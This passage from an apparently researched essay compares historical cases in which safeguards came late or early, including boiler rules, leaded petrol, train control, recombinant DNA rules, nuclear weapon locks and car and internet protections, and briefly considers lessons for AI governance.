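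One of the most scientific safeguards, the Evans safety guard, failed. It used a metal alloy that melted when the boiler overheated, setting off a warning. The Treasury had it fitted to hundreds of boats by 1855, but it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug" and an "intolerable nuisance", some tampered with it, and by the early 1860s the guard had disappeared. A crew could disable a device in its own engine room far more easily than it could cheat a yearly test. Even the legal limit on pressure was hard to enforce once a boat had left the dock.

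In April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. A strengthened safety law was already in force, but the boat was grossly overloaded and a repairer had only patched its damaged boiler. More than 1,700 people died, over half as many as in all the boiler explosions across the country between about 1816 and 1848, which killed an estimated 2,221 to 3,270. An Act of 1871 gave a central authority control of inspections, set uniform qualifications for inspectors and let them limit the number of passengers.

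### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead is a petrol additive that prevents knocking, the uneven burning of fuel in an engine. General Motors and its subsidiaries promoted it from the early 1920s. In 1924 it poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Four-fifths of them had convulsions and five died, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

The deaths proved that the concentrated additive was dangerous to handle. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was worried about people who never handled it, and he described Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did. In a speech on 21 April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens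 to the situation".

The obvious safeguard was to leave lead out of gasoline, at least until somebody had studied the effects of years of breathing the exhaust. Engineers already knew that alcohol could prevent knocking. In 1925 the problem was still small enough to stop at the source, because only a few companies made the additive and most of the cars that would burn it did not yet exist.

The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925, at which Henderson questioned whether doctors could recognise the symptoms of inhaled lead dust. The conference led to a recommendation for further study, most of which the government left to the industry. Production resumed after a brief pause.

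There was some reason to ask for more evidence, since the known victims were workers exposed to large doses and nobody had shown that traces in the street did harm. The mistake was to let sales grow while the people selling the product did most of the research. This helps explain why the evidence was still thin nearly half a century later. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a health-based limit, on 23 February 1972, few published studies supported it and officials had trouble finding scientists who would back it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The EPA went ahead, interpreting the Clean Air Act to allow prudent measures without irrefutable proof of harm.

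Catalytic converters also helped the phase-out. Lead ruins these exhaust-cleaning devices, which American carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s, so new cars needed unleaded petrol whatever their owners thought about health. Rogers's theory of preventive innovations would predict that this kind of immediate, practical benefit speeds adoption.

Virtually every country was using the lead additive at its peak in the 1970s and 1980s, and it raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, 96 years after the conference.

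The systematic review estimates that the toll includes millions of premature deaths, along with reduced intelligence in children and heart and kidney disease in adults. The figure is imprecise because lead raises the risk of illnesses that are already common. No death certificate would show that petrol had caused a particular stroke, whereas a coroner could count the dead of the Moselle. In 1925, the only identifiable victims were workers who had handled the additive, and factories could respond to their deaths with better precautions without changing the product.

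### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train that is about to collide or derail. Signals and sensors send the train limits on how fast and how far it may travel, and an onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver exceeds either.

The idea of positive train control predates the term. Congress ordered a study of automatic train control in 1906, and in 1922 regulators required simpler devices on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). By 1947 such devices covered more than 14,100 miles. Railways later stopped maintaining many of these partial safeguards because the devices were expensive to maintain, passengers were switching to road travel, and regulators let struggling railways turn them off, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control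 Systems* (2010).

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked for a study of compulsory train control where passenger trains have to meet other trains, and it kept asking. The railways tested radio-based systems with some success in the 1980s but never deployed them widely, mainly because of the cost.

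Like the railways, the regulator found in its studies of 1994, 1999 and 2004 that the safety benefits were small compared with the cost. The same was true of the final rule in 2010. Over 20 years, the regulator expected costs of $13.2 billion and benefits of $674 million, or nearly $20 spent for every $1 gained, as reported in GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010). Maintenance alone would cost about $850 million a year, compared with yearly safety benefits of $90 million.

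The benefits of positive train control (PTC) were low because the accidents it prevents were rare. Between 1987 and 1997 it would have saved about seven lives a year. At that rate, it would save 140 people over 20 years, at about $94 million a life, ignoring injuries and damage. Trespassing and accidents at level crossings caused about 95 per cent of the 7,695 railway deaths in the ten years to early 2016, and PTC as the railways installed it prevents neither. An official could reasonably have preferred to spend the money on crossings. The regulator also feared that the expense would make commuter lines cut services and push passengers onto the roads, where they would be less safe.

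These estimates are somewhat uncertain for two reasons. First, they are based on past accidents, so they are a poor guide to the risk of a much worse one, which the chemicals that trains carry could cause. In 2005 a train ran through a switch left in the wrong position and released chlorine gas, which killed nine people and forced 5,400 to leave their homes. Second, the estimates depend on what counts as a benefit. A more advanced system could have let railways run more trains and save fuel, but none chose it, partly because it cost more and partly because of the deadline. Still, a twentyfold gap is hard to close with such adjustments, so of the precautions discussed here, PTC is the most likely to have been late because its costs exceeded its benefits.

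Another obstacle was that no railway could solve the problem alone. Passenger trains often run on track owned by freight companies, and a passenger train with the new equipment gains little protection against a freight train that lacks it. Before the law changed, several freight railways were developing systems for their own purposes and had little interest in making them compatible.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver at Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal, apparently while texting, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The president signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) 34 days later, on 16 October. As with the steamboat law of 1852, Congress was already working on the bill before the accident. Trains' *PTC timeline* dates its introduction to May 2007, and the chlorine accident was one of the reasons for it.

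The law set a deadline of December 2015, which hardly any railway was on course to meet. Companies had to find radio frequencies, test complicated equipment on lines still in use, and ensure that each train could communicate with the system on any line it might enter. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed the hardware. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles. By then 41 railways had made their equipment compatible, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*.

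Fatal accidents continued while positive train control (PTC) was being installed. In December 2017 an Amtrak passenger train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve too fast near DuPont, Washington, and derailed onto a motorway, killing three passengers. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), the local transit authority had identified PTC as the way to deal with that curve, but it opened the line before the system worked and took no other precaution in its place. A retrofit can also create danger when the old protection has to be removed before the new one works. Less than two months after the DuPont derailment, an Amtrak train in South Carolina ran into a parked freight train, killing two crew members, on a stretch where the track's owner had suspended the signals for work that included preparing for PTC.

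The system was completed about 51 years after Darien. NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents in that time that it would have prevented. According to Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, the accidents that had happened by the time of its report killed 298 people and injured 6,763. Installed equipment can still go unused. In Spain in 2013, a speeding train crashed, killing 79 passengers, after somebody had turned off a malfunctioning train control system.

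### Electric wires in New York

With early electric wiring, by contrast, accidents brought action fairly quickly. In the 1880s companies strung high-voltage wires above the streets of New York, and several deaths alarmed the public. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Murder". Companies went to court to block regulation, but the city made them put the wires underground. Most of the city's electricity was off for a short time in 1889 and 1890 during this process, and candles and gas lamps lit most of the New Year's celebrations.

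Rivals tried to exploit the fear of electricity. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, argued for a ban on its competitors' alternating current and opposed burying the wires. Gas companies also played up the danger, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths. Competition did not prevent regulation, but it could easily have produced the wrong regulation.

Insurers acted on electrical hazards before the public did. In 1881, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for installing electrical equipment, and buildings that followed them got cheaper insurance. Insurers could act early because they paid for the fires and could refuse risky customers. They lacked that incentive with exhaust fumes, because they did not pay for the harm the fumes did to children.

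### Comparing the cases

| Case | Competition | Spread of the technology | Visibility of harm | From proposal to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Fierce | Fast | High | 28 years, 1824 to 1852 |
| Leaded petrol | Minor factor | Fast | Low, except in factories | 96 years worldwide, 1925 to 2021 |
| Positive train control | Minor factor | Railways already everywhere | High in each crash, low overall | 50 years, 1970 to 2020 |
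| New York wiring | Fierce | Fast | High | A few years |

The visibility of a danger predicts the length of the delay poorly. Exploding boilers and live wires were both obvious to anyone nearby, yet one problem lasted decades longer than the other. Visible disasters did strongly influence when laws passed. The laws of 1838, 1852 and 2008 each came within eleven weeks of a disaster, and each time a bill was already under way. Congress had no agreed remedy at the time of the Helen McGregor disaster in 1830, which led to a research grant and a bill that failed. Disasters seem to help a safeguard most when someone has already drafted the rule.

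Laws seem to follow accidents more reliably than they do when the cases are chosen by starting with a law and looking back for an accident. The NTSB investigated more than 150 preventable train accidents over half a century, and Congress required train control after only one of them.

Competition clearly mattered on the rivers, where it encouraged racing and cheap labour, but it explains much less about the other delays. A few powerful companies made leaded petrol and wanted to protect their profits, as a monopolist would have. The theory of external costs fits this case better than the race models do, because the people harmed could neither see the harm nor sue over it. American railways put off train control largely because they were short of money and needed one another's cooperation.

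Fast diffusion looks like a good explanation for the delay over leaded petrol. By 1972 the EPA faced a system of engines, refineries and filling stations built around the additive. Diffusion explains the steamboat case less well. Travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, but boats wore out quickly and the average age of the fleet was only a little over three years, so a rule for new boats would soon have reached most of the traffic. Entrenchment cannot account for a 28-year delay when boats were replaced that quickly. Railways had the opposite problem, because their network had stopped growing long before and every mile of protection had to be retrofitted.

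The rival explanations account for these cases at least as well as the three suspected causes. Cost is the best single explanation for the delay in train control, and poor enforcement is the best one for the failure of the 1838 steamboat law. Having few actors, which should make control easier, did not help in 1925, when the government could have dealt with a handful of producers and chose not to.

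These case histories are not a test of any explanation for the delays. The first three were chosen because their precautions were late, which introduces selection bias, and four cases are too few to separate seven or eight possible causes, most of which occur together. The lengths of the delays also depend on where one chooses to start and stop counting. Counting train control from the 1906 study makes its delay 114 years, longer than that for leaded petrol. Counting only up to the first serious attempt at a mandate shortens the delay to 47 years for leaded petrol and 38 for train control. A test of whether competition or invisibility holds safeguards back would also need cases where both were present and people took the precaution anyway.

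## Case histories: precautions taken early

Molecular biologists in the 1970s took precautions against an invisible danger that nobody could be sure existed, even though they were competing for some of the biggest discoveries in their field. This case and a few others give some idea of how safeguards can get built despite competition and invisible dangers.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

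*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had recently developed the main technique for such work and so had a lot to lose from a pause.

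The pause led to a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that its purpose was to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with the potential biohazards. Most of the scientists there wanted to get back to work. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment (the barriers between an organism and the outside world) matched the estimated risk. A few experiments remained off limits.

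The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. A separate scale covered biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level of that scale, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive an escape. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling one would leave at most about ten survivors.

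The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, compared with 28 years for the steamboat boiler rules. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the American ones depended on grants that NIH could withdraw. The techniques had no practical application yet, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), so no company had a product to protect.

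The scientists also feared that outsiders would write the rules if they did not. Lawyers at Asilomar had warned them about lawsuits. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at local universities for several months, and in 1977 Congress considered several bills but passed none. Writing their own rules also let the scientists decide how strict to be, which is a fair reason for suspicion, but critics have more often accused them of being too strict than too lax.

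Competition continued under the guidelines. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was racing to make bacteria produce human insulin, and it had to work in a military laboratory in England because of the rules on human DNA. A rival team working with the young company Genentech won the race using genes built from chemicals, which were exempt from the strictest rules. Gilbert's group probably complied because it would have lost its funding otherwise, a worse outcome than being beaten to insulin.

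### Were the DNA rules excessive?

The feared epidemic never happened. In one set of tests in the late 1970s, scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary good practice.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later came to see it as a mistake. He argued that nobody had shown the experiments were dangerous, and that the rules had delayed useful work for years, including research on tumour viruses. Berg and others replied that caution was right given what scientists knew at the time, and that it had earned them the public's trust.

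Their reply is convincing about the pause, which lasted seven months before the conference and guarded against the escape of an organism that nobody could have recalled. It is less convincing about the guidelines, which ranked many experiments by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. That ranking was not much better than a guess. But excessive precautions do much less damage when they are easy to loosen. NIH could correct the ranking without a new law and did so within a few years, while the Board of Trade left its lifeboat table unchanged for eighteen.

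### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. In 1960, several European allies had aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off within minutes. In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, the physicist Harold Agnew recalled meeting a young American soldier who was guarding four of these planes with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots climbed in and started to leave. Agnew thought the arrangement was ridiculous.

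While travelling with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Agnew proposed an electronic lock inside each bomb. He later called the lock his invention, but engineers at Sandia Laboratories had already designed a coded switch to prevent accidents. Agnew's contribution was to see that the switch could also control who could fire the weapon. When he and a Sandia engineer demonstrated the lock to the committee, the wrong lights came on, and they hid the fault by changing what they said the colours meant.

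According to Agnew, the armed forces objected that the lock implied civilians did not trust them and that the code might not arrive when they needed it. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes the problem behind the second objection as a trade-off between "always" and "never". A weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one can compromise the other (Feaver 2017).

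General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the same worry in a closed session with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), that a nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters and leave American troops with weapons they could not use. The worry was reasonable. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said that one base had been depending on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the allied commander in Paris.

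Agnew answered that troops were not supposed to fire without an order anyway, so a lost code was no worse than a lost order. He was assuming that nobody should ever use a weapon without an order from above, which was part of the dispute. One Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, liked the locks because they would let him spread his weapons out without worrying about who might use them.

President John F. Kennedy settled the argument over putting locks on nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser stopped sending the weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. That gave commanders who wanted more weapons in Europe a reason to accept the locks.

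In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out five options for putting locks on nuclear weapons. The narrowest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft on alert. The widest covered all the nuclear weapons in the European theatre, including those held by American forces, and Kennedy chose it in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Holifield's committee had pushed for the locks but thought this went too far. Its members had been worried about unstable allies, spies and saboteurs, and they saw no need for locks on American ships.

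The government asked Congress for $23.3 million. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the programme was given top priority in March 1963. Wiesner had expected installation to be complete by August 1964, but when two NATO members clashed in 1974, many short-range weapons still had no coded lock, and fitting the rest took about two more years. The president's authority produced a decision within eighteen months of Agnew's trip but was much less effective at getting the last locks fitted.

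Wiesner had also noted that any level of command could hold the combination. If the officer guarding the weapon had the combination, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it had been without the lock. The strength of the safeguard therefore depended on who held the combination, which commanders could change without altering the lock.

### The code of eight zeros

The Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States, got its lock separately. In August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to fit one until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, who later served as a Minuteman launch officer, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination, eight zeros. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the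 1960s, had been confident that the locks were working.

The Pentagon told Congress that a code of eight zeros had "never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Under a 1973 manual, crews normally kept the code switches at eight zeros, and their launch checklist had no step for entering any other number. A crew member only had to turn one switch 45 degrees.

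The manual alone doesn't refute the Air Force's account, since the zeros could have been a resting position rather than a code. The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which Blair quotes, is stronger evidence. According to that history, the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their ability to launch independently. The crews therefore had the code until it was removed, whatever its digits were.

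The change came about largely because the command wanted to save money. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty, and with only one officer awake, it needed a working lock. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* explains that the codes now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, outside the crew.

The Minuteman force had locks installed before 1977, but any crew could open them, so for years they gave no protection against a crew acting without authorisation. There were other protections, such as the rule that two people must always be present, but Blair reports that crews regularly broke that rule by sleeping, long before anyone allowed it.

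### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of these cases, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. In these cases, the precaution was to do without the technology or to impose rules so demanding that people used it much less.

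One case is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion, so even the lowest benefit at the highest cost would return $100 for every dollar spent. Climate scientists and small activist groups have still blocked most experiments. For years even writing about the idea was close to taboo. A major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006 by publishing a paper by the prominent scientist Paul Crutzen, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

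Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine, are another case. Korzekwa estimates that they might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first such trial for a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. Hospital and university ethics committees decide whether such trials can go ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), American law has required these committees for federally funded research since the 1970s, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated.

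Korzekwa reports that safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants tenfold. Technologies normally get cheaper as people build more of them, and nuclear plants did too until about 1970, when their costs began to rise. With fewer plants being built, builders got less practice at building them cheaply and safely, which kept costs high and discouraged further building.

Korzekwa attributes much of the restraint in all three cases to social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence. Regulators' incentives also mattered, because people blame officials when something they approved goes wrong but rarely for the benefits lost when they refuse something. Restraint can also sustain itself. The lack of geoengineering experiments is one reason nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and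 opponents cite that missing evidence as an argument against experiments.

Korzekwa says that some of this is speculative and that the writing is more confident than the author's beliefs. The biggest doubt is whether those who held back were really tempted. Vaccines two months earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps not much to Pfizer or Moderna. If nobody could have collected the trillions, forgoing them did not take much restraint. The project also looked specifically for cases of restraint, the opposite of the selection bias in studying disasters, so it cannot show how common restraint is.

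### When restraint does harm

Korzekwa calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and reports that holding back nuclear power has sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. The deaths came mainly from the smoke of fossil fuels burned instead. For comparison, AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 extra cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, a figure that others dispute. If both figures are roughly right, holding back nuclear power for a few years can kill as many people as the worst accident in the industry's history.

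The strict rules may be part of the reason there have been so few bad accidents, but much of the American expense probably did little to improve safety. Costs in France also rose after 1970, though much more gradually, and France has had no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. How many people died because of the American expense is less certain, because that depends on how many plants people would otherwise have built and what those plants would have replaced.

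NIH loosened its DNA rules because scientists kept doing experiments under them and learned that the danger was small. The nuclear rules slowed the construction that would have shown which precautions were worth the money. An excessive precaution is more likely to last if it also keeps people from learning that it is excessive.

### Comparing early and late precautions

| Case | Who had to comply | Who could refuse permission | Public fear | Competition |
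|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | NIH, through its grants | Low at first | Strong, for discoveries |
| Coded locks | The armed forces | The president | Low, as the plans were secret | Strong, with the Soviet Union |
| Geoengineering | A few research groups | No single body | Some suspicion | Weak |
| Nuclear power | Power companies | National regulators | High | Strong, from other fuels |
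| Challenge trials | Drug companies and universities | Ethics committees | High after scandals | Strong among vaccine makers |

Competition was strong in four of the five cases, so it is a poor predictor here of whether precautions were taken. In the race models, a team that is behind cuts its precautions to give itself a chance of winning. But a laboratory without a grant or a vaccine maker without a licence has little chance of winning, however fast it works. Skipping a precaution therefore doesn't help a team get ahead when somebody can refuse permission to any competitor that skips it.

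Having few actors made control easier but was not enough, as leaded petrol showed. It probably mattered more that NIH and the ethics committees could stop the work and did not profit when it went ahead. Kennedy wanted nuclear weapons in Europe, but he would also have been blamed if an ally had seized one. Geoengineering is the exception, because disapproval from other scientists held it back without any central authority.

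Public fear explains less about why these precautions were taken than one might expect. Kennedy ordered the locks in secret, Berg postponed his experiment before most people had heard of recombinant DNA, and American nuclear plants started getting more expensive about nine years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Fear seems to do more to keep rules in place than to get them started. Opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite decades-old accidents and scandals.

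Cost remains a serious rival explanation. The locks cost $23.3 million, a tiny fraction of the expected cost of train control, and the pause in DNA research mostly took time. But the restraint on nuclear power and challenge trials caused enormous losses. It lasted partly because the losses fell on people who never learned of them, such as patients who would have lived if a vaccine had come sooner.

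### Nuclear history as a guide to AI

AI researchers often look to nuclear weapons and nuclear power for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so explicitly. Some cover the first attempts to control the atomic bomb, and others cover rivalry between states, international agreements or domestic safety rules. The researchers who cover domestic rules are fairly optimistic that regulators can adapt methods from nuclear power, such as making developers show in advance that a risk is below a set limit.

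Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead AI while governments controlled the bomb from the start. People also disagree more about the dangers of AI than they did about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts for describing rivalry, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps identify policies likely to fail. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

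Hatz's verdict may be somewhat too favourable, because the review left out works that made no recommendations for AI. It would probably have excluded the work of a scholar who studied the nuclear cases and found no lessons in them for AI.

Private control is probably the most important of the differences for safeguards. Kennedy could order locks for weapons that his own government owned. Korzekwa adds that construction of a nuclear plant soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. A single AI system might also endanger the whole world, in which case a safety record as good as nuclear power's would not be enough.

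Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China bears on a proposal for permissive action links for AI. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies takes a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. Agnew met a legal obstacle when he wanted to help India and Pakistan put coded locks on their weapons. He said the technology was not classified, but a senior American official told him that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

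## Measurements of how fast safeguards spread

The case histories so far were chosen by people who already knew the outcomes. Counts of how many cars, websites or networks have a safeguard also cover precautions that spread uneventfully. Good counts exist for only a few technologies. American cars, the internet and the recommendations of US accident investigators are among the best measured.

### Safety features in cars

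The most detailed estimates for cars are in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute, an American non-profit that studies insurance losses, matches records of which models had which features against vehicle registrations going back to 1976. For optional features, it uses data from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers paid for them. It then fits a regression that uses only the calendar year and the model year to predict what share of vehicles have a feature, and projects that share to 2050. The projection assumes that sales grow by 0.7 per cent a year and that owners scrap their cars slightly more slowly over time.

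| Feature | First model year | Vehicles with it in 2023 | Predicted to reach 95% | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 47% | 2043 | 48 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 57% | 2040 | 38 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 28% | 2045 | 40 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | 2046 | 35 |

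The figures for stability control are slightly too high because they include every vehicle on which it was an option. A 2025 update reported by the National Safety Council projects that 55 per cent of vehicles will have automatic emergency braking by 2029.

Much of the delay comes from fleet turnover, the rate at which new cars replace old ones. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) gives the simplest calculation. With 240 million vehicles on the road and 10 million new ones a year, replacing them all takes 24 years, even if every new car has the feature from the first day.

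Carmakers usually introduce a feature in luxury models first. Suppose that every car lasts exactly 24 years and that the feature's share of new cars rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over 20 years. Between years 24 and 44, the only cars without it are those that were sold during the phase-in and have not yet been scrapped. After T years, they make up (44 − T)²/960 of the fleet. That is 20 per cent after 30 years and 5 per cent after about 37, which is close to the institute's estimates. If the phase-in took only five years, 95 per cent of the fleet would have the feature after about 25 and a half years. A law that covers only new cars can therefore save about a decade, but it doesn't add the feature to cars already sold.

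The institute's estimates of how many years a mandate would save vary. In 2012 it calculated that requiring forward collision warning on every new car from the next model year would move the 95 per cent mark from about 2050 to 2034. Three years later, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) expected a mandate to save at most six years. By then it also expected the feature to spread somewhat faster without one. The forecasts can easily be five years out. Between 2012 and 2024, the forecast date for stability control slipped from 2029 to 2034, although the law had required it on new cars since 2011.

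### Airbags and seat belts

These estimates count from when a feature goes on sale, so they leave out any earlier argument about whether to require it. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints, which are devices such as airbags that protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers fought the idea for years, mainly over cost and reliability, although General Motors put airbags in a limited number of cars in the mid-1970s. Airbags have been on continuous sale in the United States only since the 1984 model year, 15 years after the proposal.

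Regulators first tried a cheaper substitute, a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. The government ordered passive restraints in 1977, and a new administration withdrew the order in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because officials had not considered simply requiring airbags.

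A 1984 compromise required carmakers to phase in passive restraints unless states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts, which gave the industry a reason to campaign for seat belt laws. Many carmakers met the rule with belts that fastened themselves. Chrysler instead made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them heavily, so competition had begun to favour airbags. In 1991 Congress passed a law specifically requiring airbags, which took effect in stages from September 1996.

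The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) projected that driver airbags would reach 95 per cent of vehicles in 2016, 32 years after they went on continuous sale and 47 years after the first proposed rule. It projected that antilock brakes would reach the same share in 30 years, although the government never required them and early research had found no safety benefit from them. A feature can therefore get into nearly every car without a mandate, and the features that spread fastest do not always have the best evidence behind them.

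Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but only about one American in seven was wearing one in the early 1980s. Unlike an airbag, which only the manufacturer has to decide to install, a belt works only if each occupant chooses to wear it on every trip. It took separate laws to raise use. States began requiring people to wear belts in 1984, and by 2005 NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, was reporting that a record 80 per cent did.

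### Three protections for the internet

Internet protections can spread through remote software updates, without waiting for old machines to wear out. Even so, three of them have spread at very different speeds.

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so a stranger on the same network can't read or alter it. The website's owner pays for it and benefits even if no other site adopts it, because it protects that site's visitors. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but by Google's figures only 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in its Chrome browser used it in 2015. The share reached 95 to 99 per cent around 2020, and Google reported in October 2025 that it had barely changed since.

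A site needs a certificate to prove its identity, and in late 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. Around the same time, hosting companies turned encryption on by default, and browser makers reserved some new features for encrypted sites. In July 2018, Chrome began labelling all unencrypted sites "Not secure". It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most. Free certificates removed an excuse for not encrypting, but the warnings probably reached owners who had never thought about encryption, because visitors could now see that their sites lacked it.

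Before a computer connects to a site such as example.com, it looks up the site's numerical address. A forged answer can send the user to an impostor. DNSSEC protects this step by having the owner of the name sign the answers and a lookup service, usually run by the user's internet provider, check the signatures. The top level of the naming system has had signatures since 2010. Yet in 2025 owners had signed only about one in twenty .com names, and only about a third of internet users relied on lookup services that checked signatures.

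A lone adopter of DNSSEC gains little, because a signature does nothing unless someone checks it. HTTPS has reduced the benefit further, since an impostor normally lacks the right certificate, and browsers don't show visitors when a name is unsigned. Signing is also risky, because a mistake can make a site unreachable, as happened to some users of the workplace messaging service Slack when it tried to turn on DNSSEC in 2021. Even so, more than half of Dutch names are signed, largely because the organisation that runs .nl gave companies a discount for signing them.

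RPKI is a safeguard for the routes that data takes. Networks tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, but the system they use has no built-in way to verify these announcements (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, *ru-RPKI-ready*, 2025). A false announcement, whether an attack or a typing error, can divert other people's traffic. RPKI addresses this in two steps, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). The holder of the addresses publishes a record of which network may announce them, and other networks then reject announcements that contradict the record.

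These records have been available since 2011, but they did not cover most routes for IPv4, the more widely used type of internet address, until May 2024. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found 60.3 per cent of those routes valid in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. At that pace the rest would take six to seven years, though adoption usually slows towards the end.

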